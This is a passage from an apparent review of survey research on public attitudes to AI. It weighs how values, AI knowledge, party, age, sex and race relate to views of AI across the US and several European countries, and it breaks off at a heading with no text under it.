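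But the students also differed from the public in all four values. On standardised scales, they were less individualist (by 0.53 points), less techno-sceptical (0.51), less risk-averse (0.27) and more egalitarian (0.26). The patterns O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found among the public suggest that lower techno-scepticism and higher egalitarianism should make the students keener on AI, while lower individualism and risk aversion should make them less keen. If values explain the gap between the students and the public, techno-scepticism probably accounts for most of it.

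The students were also younger than the public, had higher incomes, and were more often men (81 per cent, compared with 49 per cent). Almost all had analytical jobs, compared with only a quarter of the public. Among the public, each of these characteristics was associated with more support for AI. People who like technology are also more likely to enrol in an AI course. Because the students answered only at the end of the course, the survey can't show whether the course changed anyone's mind.

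Training may have affected how well people distinguish between uses of AI. The students strongly supported self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the automation of work, but were wary of weapons, predictive policing and recommendation systems. They were slightly less likely than the public to think that recommendation systems benefit society. The two groups gave almost the same average answer on government regulation. These results contradict a crude version of the deficit model, which would predict that the students would be more positive about everything to do with AI. Other comparisons of experts with the public measure knowledge more directly.

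### Do later surveys find the same pattern?

Americans have become more concerned about AI since 2021. Values tend to change slowly, so they are unlikely to explain that rise, although they might explain who became concerned. The 2021 survey took place before ChatGPT was released, when many respondents had little experience of AI to judge from.

Later surveys measured values differently, so they are hard to compare directly with the American one. In *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (2023), Većkalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues studied attitudes to AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing in two Dutch samples totalling 614 people. They compared several beliefs at once to see which best predicted scepticism. Spirituality was a key predictor for all three technologies, whereas religiosity consistently predicted scepticism only about gene editing. People averse to tampering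 with nature were also more sceptical about all three.

Political ideology made no difference in the Dutch study, according to an announcement by the University of Amsterdam (2023), whereas conservatives in the American survey were less favourable to AI. The psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens, who worked on the Dutch study, distinguished between religious and spiritual people because the Netherlands is highly secular and more of its people now identify as spiritual. An American poll with questions only about religion would not capture this difference.

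The Dutch result about nature is more informative about attitudes to AI than to gene editing. Editing human genes is plainly tampering with nature, so people who object to one will naturally object to the other. AI doesn't alter nature in the same way, so these people's scepticism about AI suggests a broader unease about humans overreaching. Spiritual people also tended to trust science less, which partly accounted for their scepticism. This result is harder to interpret because distrust of science is already close to being an opinion about technology.

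A Hungarian survey from autumn 2024 used a questionnaire that has nothing to do with technology. Horváth and Molnár (2026), in *AI-related attitude segments in Hungary*, gave 415 people the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale and a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, in which people say how much they resemble a series of short portraits of other people. They then divided respondents into three groups by their attitudes to AI and compared the groups' values:

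- The positive group stood out for universalism, stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement) and hedonism.
- The negative group stood out for self-direction (independence of thought and action) and tradition.
- The ambivalent group stood out for power, security, conformity and tradition.

This partly confirms the American pattern. Universalism includes concern for equality, so its prominence in the positive group agrees with the finding that egalitarians favoured AI. Security is the value closest to risk aversion, but it was prominent among ambivalent people and not among supporters. The negative group is the hardest to explain, because it combined self-direction with tradition, and these conflict in Schwartz's theory. Perhaps some of its members fear losing their independence to machines, while others want to keep things as they are. But with 415 people in three groups, and only two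 portraits for most values, the combination could also be due to chance.

In a study of 472 people in Serbia, men who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation had more negative attitudes to ChatGPT, while women who scored higher had more positive ones. Right-wing authoritarianism combines respect for authority and tradition with a desire for social order, and social dominance orientation is a preference for inequality between groups. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues published the study, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, in October 2026.

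Social dominance is almost the reverse of egalitarianism, so the Serbian men fit the American pattern and the women contradict it. An average over both sexes could have hidden both relationships. Other researchers would need to replicate this sex difference before treating it as real, because Jovančević and colleagues tested many traits, and testing more combinations of trait and sex makes a chance finding more likely. The researchers had expected that authoritarian people might dislike ChatGPT because it gives out information freely, without necessarily supporting authoritarian views. That fits the result for men but doesn't explain why the women differed.

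The effect of authoritarianism on attitudes to AI may also depend on the kind of AI. Jovančević and colleagues cite a study by Asbrock and colleagues in which authoritarian people were slightly more favourable to AI in self-driving cars and much more favourable to AI in surveillance. This resembles the American finding that conservatives disliked AI in general but were keener on predictive policing. In both cases, people seem to have judged AI by its purpose, which questions about AI in general would miss.

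### Does techno-scepticism just repeat people's views of AI?

Techno-scepticism may predict attitudes to AI mainly because it is itself an attitude to technology. A person who thinks technology has become dangerous has partly answered the question of whether AI is beneficial. If this explanation is right, the American survey shows mostly that people who dislike technology dislike AI, and it provides little evidence about the influence of values. Techno-scepticism is not strictly a value, because it concerns only technology.

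Asking about values before mentioning AI does not remove this problem. It stops the AI questions from influencing the earlier answers, but in 2021 some people who worried about "where all this technology is leading" surely already had AI in mind. The problem is more obvious in the Serbian study, which used attitudes to AI in general as one predictor of attitudes to ChatGPT. Its finding that people with negative views of AI worried about ChatGPT is hardly surprising. Dake's egalitarianism scale had a similar flaw.

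A reasonable defence of the scale is that a general attitude can explain a specific one without being identical to it, just as a general distrust of politicians can help explain why somebody distrusts a new mayor. People can be uneasy about technology and still make an exception for medical AI. One of the four statements also concerns profit, so the scale partly measures distrust of business, which people apply to food and medicine as well as to computers. People who dislike technology may not want the government to control it, so circularity is a weaker objection to the results on regulation than to those on benefit.

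This defence shows that techno-scepticism is worth measuring, but not that it explains where attitudes come from. If people fear AI because they fear technology, we still need to know why they fear technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues allow that individualism and egalitarianism might give rise to techno-scepticism. If so, these broader values would influence attitudes to AI partly through techno-scepticism, and a model that includes techno-scepticism alongside them would understate their importance.

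A fair test would therefore leave out techno-scepticism and measure how much individualism, egalitarianism and risk aversion add to what demographic characteristics explain. For perceived personal benefit, they could add anything from almost nothing to the full 14 points that all four values added. The earlier example with invented correlations shows how small the addition could be. Risk aversion alone explained 1 per cent of the variance in support for AI, techno-scepticism alone explained 16 per cent, and the two together explained about 17 per cent. A report that "values" explained 17 per cent would be accurate but would mislead readers about how much risk aversion mattered.

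Some relationship between values and views of AI remains in surveys whose value questions don't mention technology. The Hungarian groups differed on Schwartz's values, and spirituality predicted scepticism in the Netherlands. Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021), in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, asked 387 people in the US about Hofstede's dimensions as personal values. People who were more collectivist, more masculine in Hofstede's sense or more averse to uncertainty were more likely to question AI recommendations that seemed biased by race or gender. The researchers had predicted this for collectivists, reasoning that they consider how a decision affects other people. But keen supporters of AI might also question a biased recommendation, so questioning one doesn't necessarily mean opposing AI.

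None of these three studies shows that broad values have a large effect, and the direction of the effect varies. Caution was associated with support for AI in the American survey but with ambivalence in Hungary. Concern for equality was more consistently associated with favourable views, in the US, in Hungary and among Serbian men, which counts against the expectation that egalitarians will be the main opponents of AI. The American finding may be out of date. In 2021 liberals saw more benefit in AI than conservatives did, but by September 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think that AI was developing too quickly. These are different judgements, and party is only a rough guide to egalitarianism, so researchers would have to repeat the 2021 questions to find out whether American egalitarians have changed their minds.

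## Studies that measure what people know about AI

The survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test knowledge, so testing the deficit model requires studies that measure it directly. Those studies support the model more than its reputation suggests, at least for science in general.

### Knowledge and attitudes to science

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering 1989 to 2004. The surveys included short quizzes with true-or-false statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves" (false). For each survey, the researchers estimated how well quiz scores predicted attitudes to science among people of the same sex, age and education, then pooled the estimates. People who knew more were slightly more favourable to science.

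*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a pooled coefficient of 0.14. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz were 0.14 standard deviations more favourable towards science (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). Knowledge therefore explained roughly 2 per cent of the variance in attitudes. Sturgis and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries and found a coefficient of 0.158. Better-informed people were more positive about science in every country except Morocco, so the relationship is not limited to rich Western societies.

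The link between knowledge and attitudes may also be stronger than these correlations, because short quizzes measure knowledge badly and random error pulls correlations towards zero. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of variance that is not random error. If the quiz and the attitude scale each had a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.14 would become 0.28, and explained variance would rise from 2 to 8 per cent. The quiz in the 144-country survey was especially crude, with three questions, one of which asked whether people had ever heard of a vaccine.

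The deficit model does worse on particular technologies. Allum and colleagues found that the relationship between knowledge and attitudes varied little between countries but more between fields of science. They cite British research in which people with more textbook knowledge favoured science in general but were less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study they cite, people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for it or strongly against it. AI is also a particular and disputed technology, so the figure of 0.14 may be a poor guide to attitudes towards it.

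### Quiz scores and self-ratings

Studies in which people rate their own knowledge of AI usually support the deficit model. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany and found that those who rated themselves more ready to deal with AI saw more benefit in it (a correlation of 0.27) and less risk (−0.18). In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who rated their own AI literacy higher were more tolerant of writers who had used AI.

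But liking AI could also raise people's ratings of their own AI literacy. *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023), which introduced a self-rating questionnaire, found that people who rated themselves higher also had more positive attitudes toward AI. Its explanation was that people who like AI probably spend more time on it and become more competent as a result. They may also overestimate themselves.

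A quiz and a self-rating can give opposite results for the same people. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 401 online workers how often they had used various AI tools in the previous six months. People who described themselves as readier to adopt new technology had used AI more (0.17), while people who scored higher on a quiz about AI had used it less (about −0.28). The quiz scores and self-descriptions were positively correlated (0.27). A researcher who used readiness to measure knowledge would have concluded that knowledgeable people use AI more.

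For science in general, tested and self-rated knowledge give more consistent results. Sturgis and colleagues found that both were associated with favourable attitudes, and that each association remained when they included both measures in one model.

### Teachers who understood AI trusted it more

Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2023), in *Teachers’ trust and perceptions of AI in education*, included both knowledge and values in one model. Between November 2022 and June 2023 they surveyed 508 school teachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the US. To measure understanding, they asked teachers which of five descriptions of AI was closest. Choosing "an algorithm for making decisions based on big data" earned a point, for example, while "autonomous robots" lost one. They measured confidence separately, by asking teachers how much they knew about AI in education and how confident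 they felt discussing it.

Teachers who understood AI better saw more benefits in educational AI, had fewer concerns about it and trusted it more, even compared with teachers in the same country who had similar confidence and values. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.10 points more trust on a five-point scale. Understanding scores can range from −2 to 2.5, so the predicted difference in trust between the lowest and highest possible scores is only 0.45 points. The equivalent difference for confidence is 0.64 points. Viberg and colleagues suggest that training corrects misconceptions about AI and gives teachers the confidence to use it.

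Values also predicted attitudes among teachers with the same understanding of AI. Teachers who were more averse to uncertainty trusted AI more (0.14 per point on a five-point scale), the reverse of what researchers usually expect from Hofstede's theory. Those who thought more about the long term also trusted it more (0.12). Teachers with more masculine values, in Hofstede's sense, saw fewer benefits and had more concerns, and more collectivist teachers also had more concerns. These results directly support the modest claim that values help predict attitudes beyond what knowledge predicts.

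The comparison between values and knowledge was uneven, though, because the survey had 26 statements about values and only one question about understanding. That question may also have measured attitudes. The researchers associated the answer "autonomous robots" with *Terminator*-like science fiction, so a teacher who chose it lost a point for poor understanding but may also have been expressing fear.

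Understanding did not explain the differences in trust between the national samples either. Norwegian teachers trusted AI 0.72 points less than Brazilian teachers with similar understanding and values, a larger gap than the one predicted between teachers with the lowest and highest understanding scores. But the samples were not representative (all the American teachers came from one school district in New York state), so the gap may not hold for Norwegian and Brazilian teachers in general.

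### People who scored higher on quizzes wanted AI less

Most people share the intuition behind the deficit model. Tully and colleagues asked 301 people online how knowledge of AI relates to wanting to use it. About 64 per cent thought that people who know more want to use it more, and 17 per cent that they want to use it less. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at better-informed customers.

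The researchers then tested the idea with two multiple-choice quizzes, one with 25 questions they developed themselves and one with 17 questions that chatbots wrote. In each study below, people with lower scores were more receptive to AI. The percentages are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Variance explained by quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 US undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | 5% |
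| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months | 8% |
| 1,006 US adults, matched to the population | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks, such as making up a funny story | 10% |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with general statements, such as that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 0.5% |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | 4% |

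The link was strongest when people chose between a human and an AI for particular tasks, and it almost disappeared for the general statements, which come closest to measuring whether people think AI is a good thing.

Tully and colleagues think that less knowledgeable people are more receptive to AI because it seems magical to them. Someone who assumes that judging a joke takes a sense of humour will be more amazed that a computer can do it than someone who knows that the program matches patterns in earlier jokes. In the representative American sample, people with lower quiz scores agreed more strongly that AI seemed magical, but this accounted for only about 10 to 30 per cent of the link between scores and receptivity.

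Although people who knew less about AI were more favourable towards it in some respects, they thought it was less capable and less ethical, and they were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. The deficit model was right on those points, but it rests on the mistaken assumption that people who fear a technology less will also want it more.

A further study of 1,006 people compared tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, with similar tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. With each extra correct answer on the quiz, people's preference for AI fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for the first kind of task and rose by 0.08 points for the second. This reversal is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because if knowledgeable people generally disliked AI, their preference for it would have fallen for both kinds of task.

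Careless answers could also produce a similar pattern. People who click without reading get low quiz scores and tend to give ratings near the middle of the scale. They would therefore seem keener on AI than attentive people for tasks where attentive people reject it, and less keen where attentive people welcome it. The researchers screened for attention, and the result stayed significant without the 42 per cent of undergraduates who failed the check. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but a participant can pass a check such as "what is 12 − 4?" and still rush through a long quiz.

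A reanalysis has also narrowed the finding about past use. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the four other kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps). Among people of similar age, income and general knowledge, quiz scores hardly predicted the use of writing assistants. The estimated chance of never having used one was 27 per cent for people scoring two standard deviations below average and 35 per cent for people scoring two above. For the other tools, the chance rose from 50 to 82 per cent over the same range.

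When Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's control variables, the link for writing assistants became statistically significant, so it may be weak rather than absent. The data show more clearly that low scorers had tried more kinds of AI tool, which doesn't necessarily make them more favourable to AI. Careless answering could also have affected this result. For each of the less common tools, between 65 and 78 per cent of participants had never used it, so anyone who clicked at random would appear unusually experienced.

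These findings and the teacher survey conflict less than they seem to. In both, better-informed people worried less about AI. The teacher survey asked about AI that assists teachers, such as by spotting pupils who are off task, whereas many of the tasks in the American studies involved creativity or personal judgement. A teacher could trust AI to spot inattentive pupils and still not want it to do creative or personal work.

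### Why experts differ from the public

Experts are more favourable to AI than the public, as would be expected if knowledge makes people favourable to it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI researchers with the 1,100 Germans from their earlier study. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments in the next ten years, such as AI driving cars or running companies. The ratings below run from −100 to +100.

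| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | 25 | 13 |
| Risky | 19 | 35 |
| Useful | 15 | −5 |
| Positive overall | −4 | −20 |

Experts saw more benefit and less risk, but even they were slightly negative overall, partly because the list included developments that hardly anyone would welcome, such as AI destroying humanity. The gap between the groups is therefore more informative than either group's average.

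The experts differed from the public in age and sex as well as knowledge. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78 per cent were men, compared with 48 per cent. Brauner and colleagues did not adjust for either difference. In their earlier analysis of the German public, sex made no significant difference to perceived risk or benefit, but older people saw more risk and less benefit. If age has the same effect among experts, it would explain roughly 30 per cent of the gap in perceived benefit and 40 per cent of the gap in perceived risk.

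The rest of the gap may not come from knowledge either. AI researchers' careers depend on AI, and many probably chose the field because they already thought it promising. The study did not compare the two groups' incomes or values. It also recruited the experts through professional contacts and emails to about 450 researchers, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues has the same problem, because its students differed from the public in values as well as training. To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to compare experts with people of similar age, income and values who work in a field that AI neither helps nor threatens.

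### Would teaching people about AI change their attitudes?

None of these comparisons shows that people would change their minds if they learned more. A trial could test this by teaching one randomly chosen group about AI, giving another an unrelated lesson, and measuring both groups' knowledge and attitudes before the lessons and some months later. If Tully and colleagues are right, learning about AI should make people less keen on using it for tasks that seem to need human qualities. Based on the teacher survey, we would expect it to increase trust. Tully and colleagues call for research on the effects of teaching, but warn that it is hard to raise AI literacy in a short time.

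In 2022, Nazaretsky and colleagues evaluated a training programme for teachers. According to Viberg and colleagues, the teachers learned how AI can help assess pupils' work, which dispelled some of their misconceptions, and by the end they were more willing to use AI in their classrooms. But the programme was designed to increase trust, so it may have persuaded the teachers as much as it educated them. They also learned about a tool for their own work, which might not affect their views on AI in policing or warfare.

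In a supplementary study, Tully and colleagues encouraged people to base their choices on how capable and efficient AI is. This seemed to weaken the link between quiz scores and receptivity to AI, although the evidence was only suggestive. If the effect is real, better- and worse-informed people differ in receptivity partly because they have different considerations in mind, and a reminder could change those without teaching them anything. Any trial of AI lessons should report results separately for people with different worldviews, who may react differently to the same lesson.

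### What knowledge changes and what it leaves alone

Better-informed people seem to distinguish more sharply between different uses and outcomes of AI. The experts rated self-driving cars at +50 overall, compared with +4 among the public, and thought it far less likely that AI would destroy humanity (−76, compared with −20). Yet they were much more negative about AI dividing society (−78, compared with −40), which both groups considered about equally likely. Chance must account for some of the wider spread in the experts' ratings, because only about 25 experts rated each development and an average of so few ratings can easily be off by 12 points. But chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as these three.

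The kind of knowledge also matters. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood more about AI ethics found uses of AI slightly less acceptable. People with stronger general AI skills (awareness, use and evaluation of AI) were neither more nor less accepting of personal uses, but they were more confident in their judgements. This resembles the older finding about biotechnology that well-informed people held stronger views but did not agree with each other. A course on how neural networks work and a course on biased hiring software might therefore have opposite effects on acceptance of AI, even though both would raise AI literacy.

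Knowledge seems to have much less effect on which developments people prefer. Experts and the public ranked the 71 developments in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two groups' average ratings of how positive each one was. They differed more in how they weighed risks against benefits. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in experts' overall judgements, and about twice as much in the public's. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI makes its risks less important to experts, but the difference could also reflect experts' values.

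## Surveys comparing social groups and following them over time

Social groups, such as experts and the public, differ in many ways at once, so a gap in their attitudes to AI can have several causes. Democrats may judge AI differently from Republicans because they take their party's side, hold different values, have jobs that AI threatens more, or are more or less familiar with it. Most polls record people's groups and how often they use AI, but not their values. Polls can still help narrow down the causes, because each cause would produce gaps on different questions and at different times.

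### The American parties have changed places

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Republicans were the more worried party by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025) found in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that this gap had closed by 9–15 June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

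Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 and his embrace of AI explain only part of the change. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. But Democratic concern had already risen from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023, under a Democratic president, and rose only 5 points more by 2025. Some voters also change parties. If people who liked AI moved from the Democrats to the Republicans, both parties' averages would shift without anyone changing their mind about AI.

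By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans on most questions, though the gap varied widely. The figures below come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults from 16 June to 19 July 2026 on what kind of impact they expected AI to have over the next ten years.

| Expect a negative impact on | Democrats | Republicans | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
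|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 67% | 35% |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 51% | 29% |
| Accuracy of news online | 57% | 45% | 63% | 43% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 72% | 64% |
| The US as a whole | 41% | 36% | 47% | 30% |

The party gap is 21 points on the environment, but it is small enough to be due to chance on the US as a whole. In an earlier wave of the survey (17 February to 20 March 2026), 57 per cent of each party expected AI to be good for medical research. The AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September 2026 found a similar pattern. Labow reports that the parties gave similar priority to protecting workers and promoting innovation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that the parties differed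 more on other goals. Republicans gave higher priority to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

The parties therefore disagree most about AI where it bears on issues that already divided them. Technical knowledge seems unlikely to explain this pattern, but values and party loyalty both could. A Democrat may oppose AI's energy use because she cares about the environment, or because she knows that Democrats are expected to oppose it.

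Estimates of the party gap also vary between polls. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from 29 May to 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the gap was 22 points, mainly because fewer Republicans (54 per cent) thought so. The gap may have widened during the midterm election campaign, but the two polls used different samples, so only a repeat by the same pollster could confirm this.

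Questions about who should regulate AI mostly measure what people think of the regulator. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. People's views of AI itself can't explain this reversal, because both questions were in the same survey. In a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center likewise found that people who viewed the EU, the US or China favourably overall generally trusted it to regulate AI.

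### Signals from party leaders

If people take their views of AI from their party, they need to know its position. Republican leaders have disagreed. In July 2025 Trump published a plan to speed up AI development by removing regulation, but that month the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By autumn 2026, even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but Trump was arguing against one because China might gain an advantage. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wrote in April 2026 that AI threatens jobs, equality and democracy.

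Many voters do not trust their own party on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it, and roughly three in ten in each party thought neither was.

Opinions of some AI companies have divided along party lines. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024. The party gap for Anthropic was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

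This small gap could mean that Republicans ignored the president's quarrel with Anthropic. It could also mean that the quarrel cancelled a Republican lead that Anthropic would otherwise have shared with OpenAI. Experiments that vary which party backs a position can better test whether people follow such signals.

It is also unclear whether Republicans are becoming more favourable to AI. In the Axios poll, 44 per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026. These results could both be right, because trust in businesses' use of AI is different from an opinion of AI itself. But people often misremember their past opinions, so measuring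 an opinion twice is more reliable than asking people how it has changed.

### Young Americans: jobs and other worries

Americans under 30 used to be the least worried age group. Park reports the yearly percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI, up to June 2026.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
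| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65+ | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

People entering and leaving the under-30 group between 2021 and 2026 can't account for the whole rise in concern. Those aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were about 23 to 34 in 2026, and by then more than half of each of the two youngest age groups were more concerned than excited about AI. Many members of that generation must have changed their minds.

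Concern about jobs is the most obvious reason. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026, while among people aged 65 and over it rose from 58 to 63 per cent. But people aged 30 to 49 are more worried than under-30s about their own jobs. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 44 per cent of them worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 29 per cent of under-30s. Excluding those who were not working, the figures are about 48 and 33 per cent.

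The order reverses when the question is about other people in the respondent's position. In the poll that Axios reported, 42 per cent of Generation Z (people born roughly between 1997 and 2012) expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33 per cent of millennials, the generation before. Young adults may see AI as a threat to their generation, as social identity theory would suggest. A simpler explanation is that someone looking for a first job has no job to lose, so the Annenberg question doesn't cover much of what young people fear.

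Young adults' concerns also extend well beyond work. Yam and colleagues found that they had become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI in medicine would improve patients' health. In the Annenberg survey, the widest age gap was on the environment. Many older people were unsure about that question, but even excluding unsure respondents, 71 per cent of under-30s were concerned, compared with 45 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Fear for jobs may have turned some young people against AI in general, but concern for the environment is probably a separate reason.

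In many other countries young adults are still the more enthusiastic group. In Israel, for example, Pew found that 46 per cent of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned, compared with 15 per cent of those aged 50 and over. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports an online survey from July and August 2025 in which 40 per cent of Generation Z in the US and India called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 13 per cent in China and 12 per cent in Japan. People in different countries may use "very serious" differently, but such wide differences suggest that youth alone does not determine people's views.

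### Men and women, and racial groups

American women view AI less favourably than men do, although they are now about as likely to use it. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 39 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women used chatbots in 2024. In a survey conducted on 17–23 February 2026, the figures were 50 and 47 per cent. But in the same survey, 22 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on society, and women were 10 percentage points more likely to think it was advancing too quickly.

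Familiarity may still explain part of this gap, since men were more likely to use chatbots daily (27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of women) and to have heard a lot about AI (55 per cent, compared with 41 per cent). It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Pew has found similar differences between male and female AI experts. Men may also benefit more from the technology, since 35 per cent of men said chatbots helped their productivity, compared with 25 per cent of women. However, people who like chatbots may overrate how much they help.

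Young men may be an exception to the pessimism of their generation. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found in December 2025 that 49 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of AI, compared with 57 per cent of men and 63 per cent of men under 55. Those figures imply about 41 per cent for women. But the under-55 group includes 50-year-olds, so its result is weak evidence about men in their twenties, and pollsters seldom publish results by age and sex together.

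Asian Americans are the racial group most favourable to AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* that 41 per cent of Asian adults expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 20 per cent for the worse, compared with 21 and 33 per cent of white adults. The researchers found the same pattern among people of similar sex, age, income and education, so the gap is not simply due to Asian Americans being younger or better educated. Most published polls do not make this adjustment.

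But the adjustment did not account for familiarity with AI, occupation or values. Asian adults were more likely than white adults to use chatbots (70 per cent compared with 46 per cent), and more of them may work in jobs that benefit from AI. Some may also have grown up with a more favourable view of technology. The survey covered only English-speaking Asian adults, who may differ from other Asian adults.

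These results only partly match the pattern Kahan and his collaborators found for environmental risks, which white men rated lower than other people did. Men are more favourable to AI, but 43 per cent of white adults expected AI to harm society, compared with 35 per cent of Black and 36 per cent of Hispanic adults. Part of that difference is because fewer white adults were unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, the figures are about 49, 43 and 44 per cent.

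### Religion and occupation

Few of these polls publish results by religion or occupation. The 2026 Pew report on AI has chapters on age, sex and race, but none on religion or occupation. Asking only about religion would miss the link between spirituality and scepticism that Većkalov and colleagues found in the Netherlands. A churchgoer may also follow a religious leader's position on AI without being personally devout, and a question about attendance can't distinguish the leader's influence from personal devotion.

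Occupation matters because it affects both familiarity with AI and the risk of being replaced by it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, and a teacher in Utah who regularly used AI to prepare lessons but worried about its effects on children. In the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, 35 per cent of Democrats worried about losing their job or hours, compared with 21 per cent of Republicans. Part of the party gap in attitudes may therefore come from the jobs and ages of each party's voters. Researchers could measure this composition effect if they recorded occupation in detail.

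### Belonging to a group and identifying with it

People can belong to a group without caring much about it. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members, so its "Democrats" include both committed activists and people who vote for the party reluctantly. A 24-year-old belongs to Generation Z whether or not she thinks of herself that way.

Social identity theory predicts that attitudes to AI differ more between strongly committed Democrats and Republicans than between weakly committed ones. The Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC reports do not publish results by strength of attachment, so they cannot be used to test this prediction or to find out whether women who identify strongly as women are warier of AI than other women. Identity may explain some of the gaps above, but that remains mostly an assumption. Pollsters could begin to test it by asking respondents how important the group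 is to them.

### Attitudes have changed faster than values usually do

Repeated surveys offer another way to test the role of values, because values usually change too slowly to cause a large shift in attitudes within a few years. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18 to 9 per cent between 2021 and 2026, while the share who were more concerned than excited rose by 15 points. Nearly all of that rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Pew conducted this panel's surveys entirely online until June 2024, so a change in polling methods did not cause it.

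Gallup's results are even harder to explain by a change in values, because people's basic values would have had to shift one way and then back within three years. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36 to 47 per cent between 2025 and 2026.

The evidence that values change slowly is somewhat indirect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread and change, describes an analysis of the European Social Survey in which the distribution of answers varied less from year to year than between countries or topics. The analysis was about opinions, but values are thought to be more lasting, so they are probably at least as stable. However, a distribution can stay the same even when many individuals change in opposite directions.

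If the premise holds, changes in values did not cause the rise in concern. More likely causes include the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, news about job losses and people's own experience with chatbots. Values may still determine who reacts to such events. Concern among Democrats rose 20 points between 2021 and 2025, while concern among Republicans ended only about 4 points higher. Either something about Democrats made them more likely to become concerned, or something about Republicans held their concern down.

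### Following the same people

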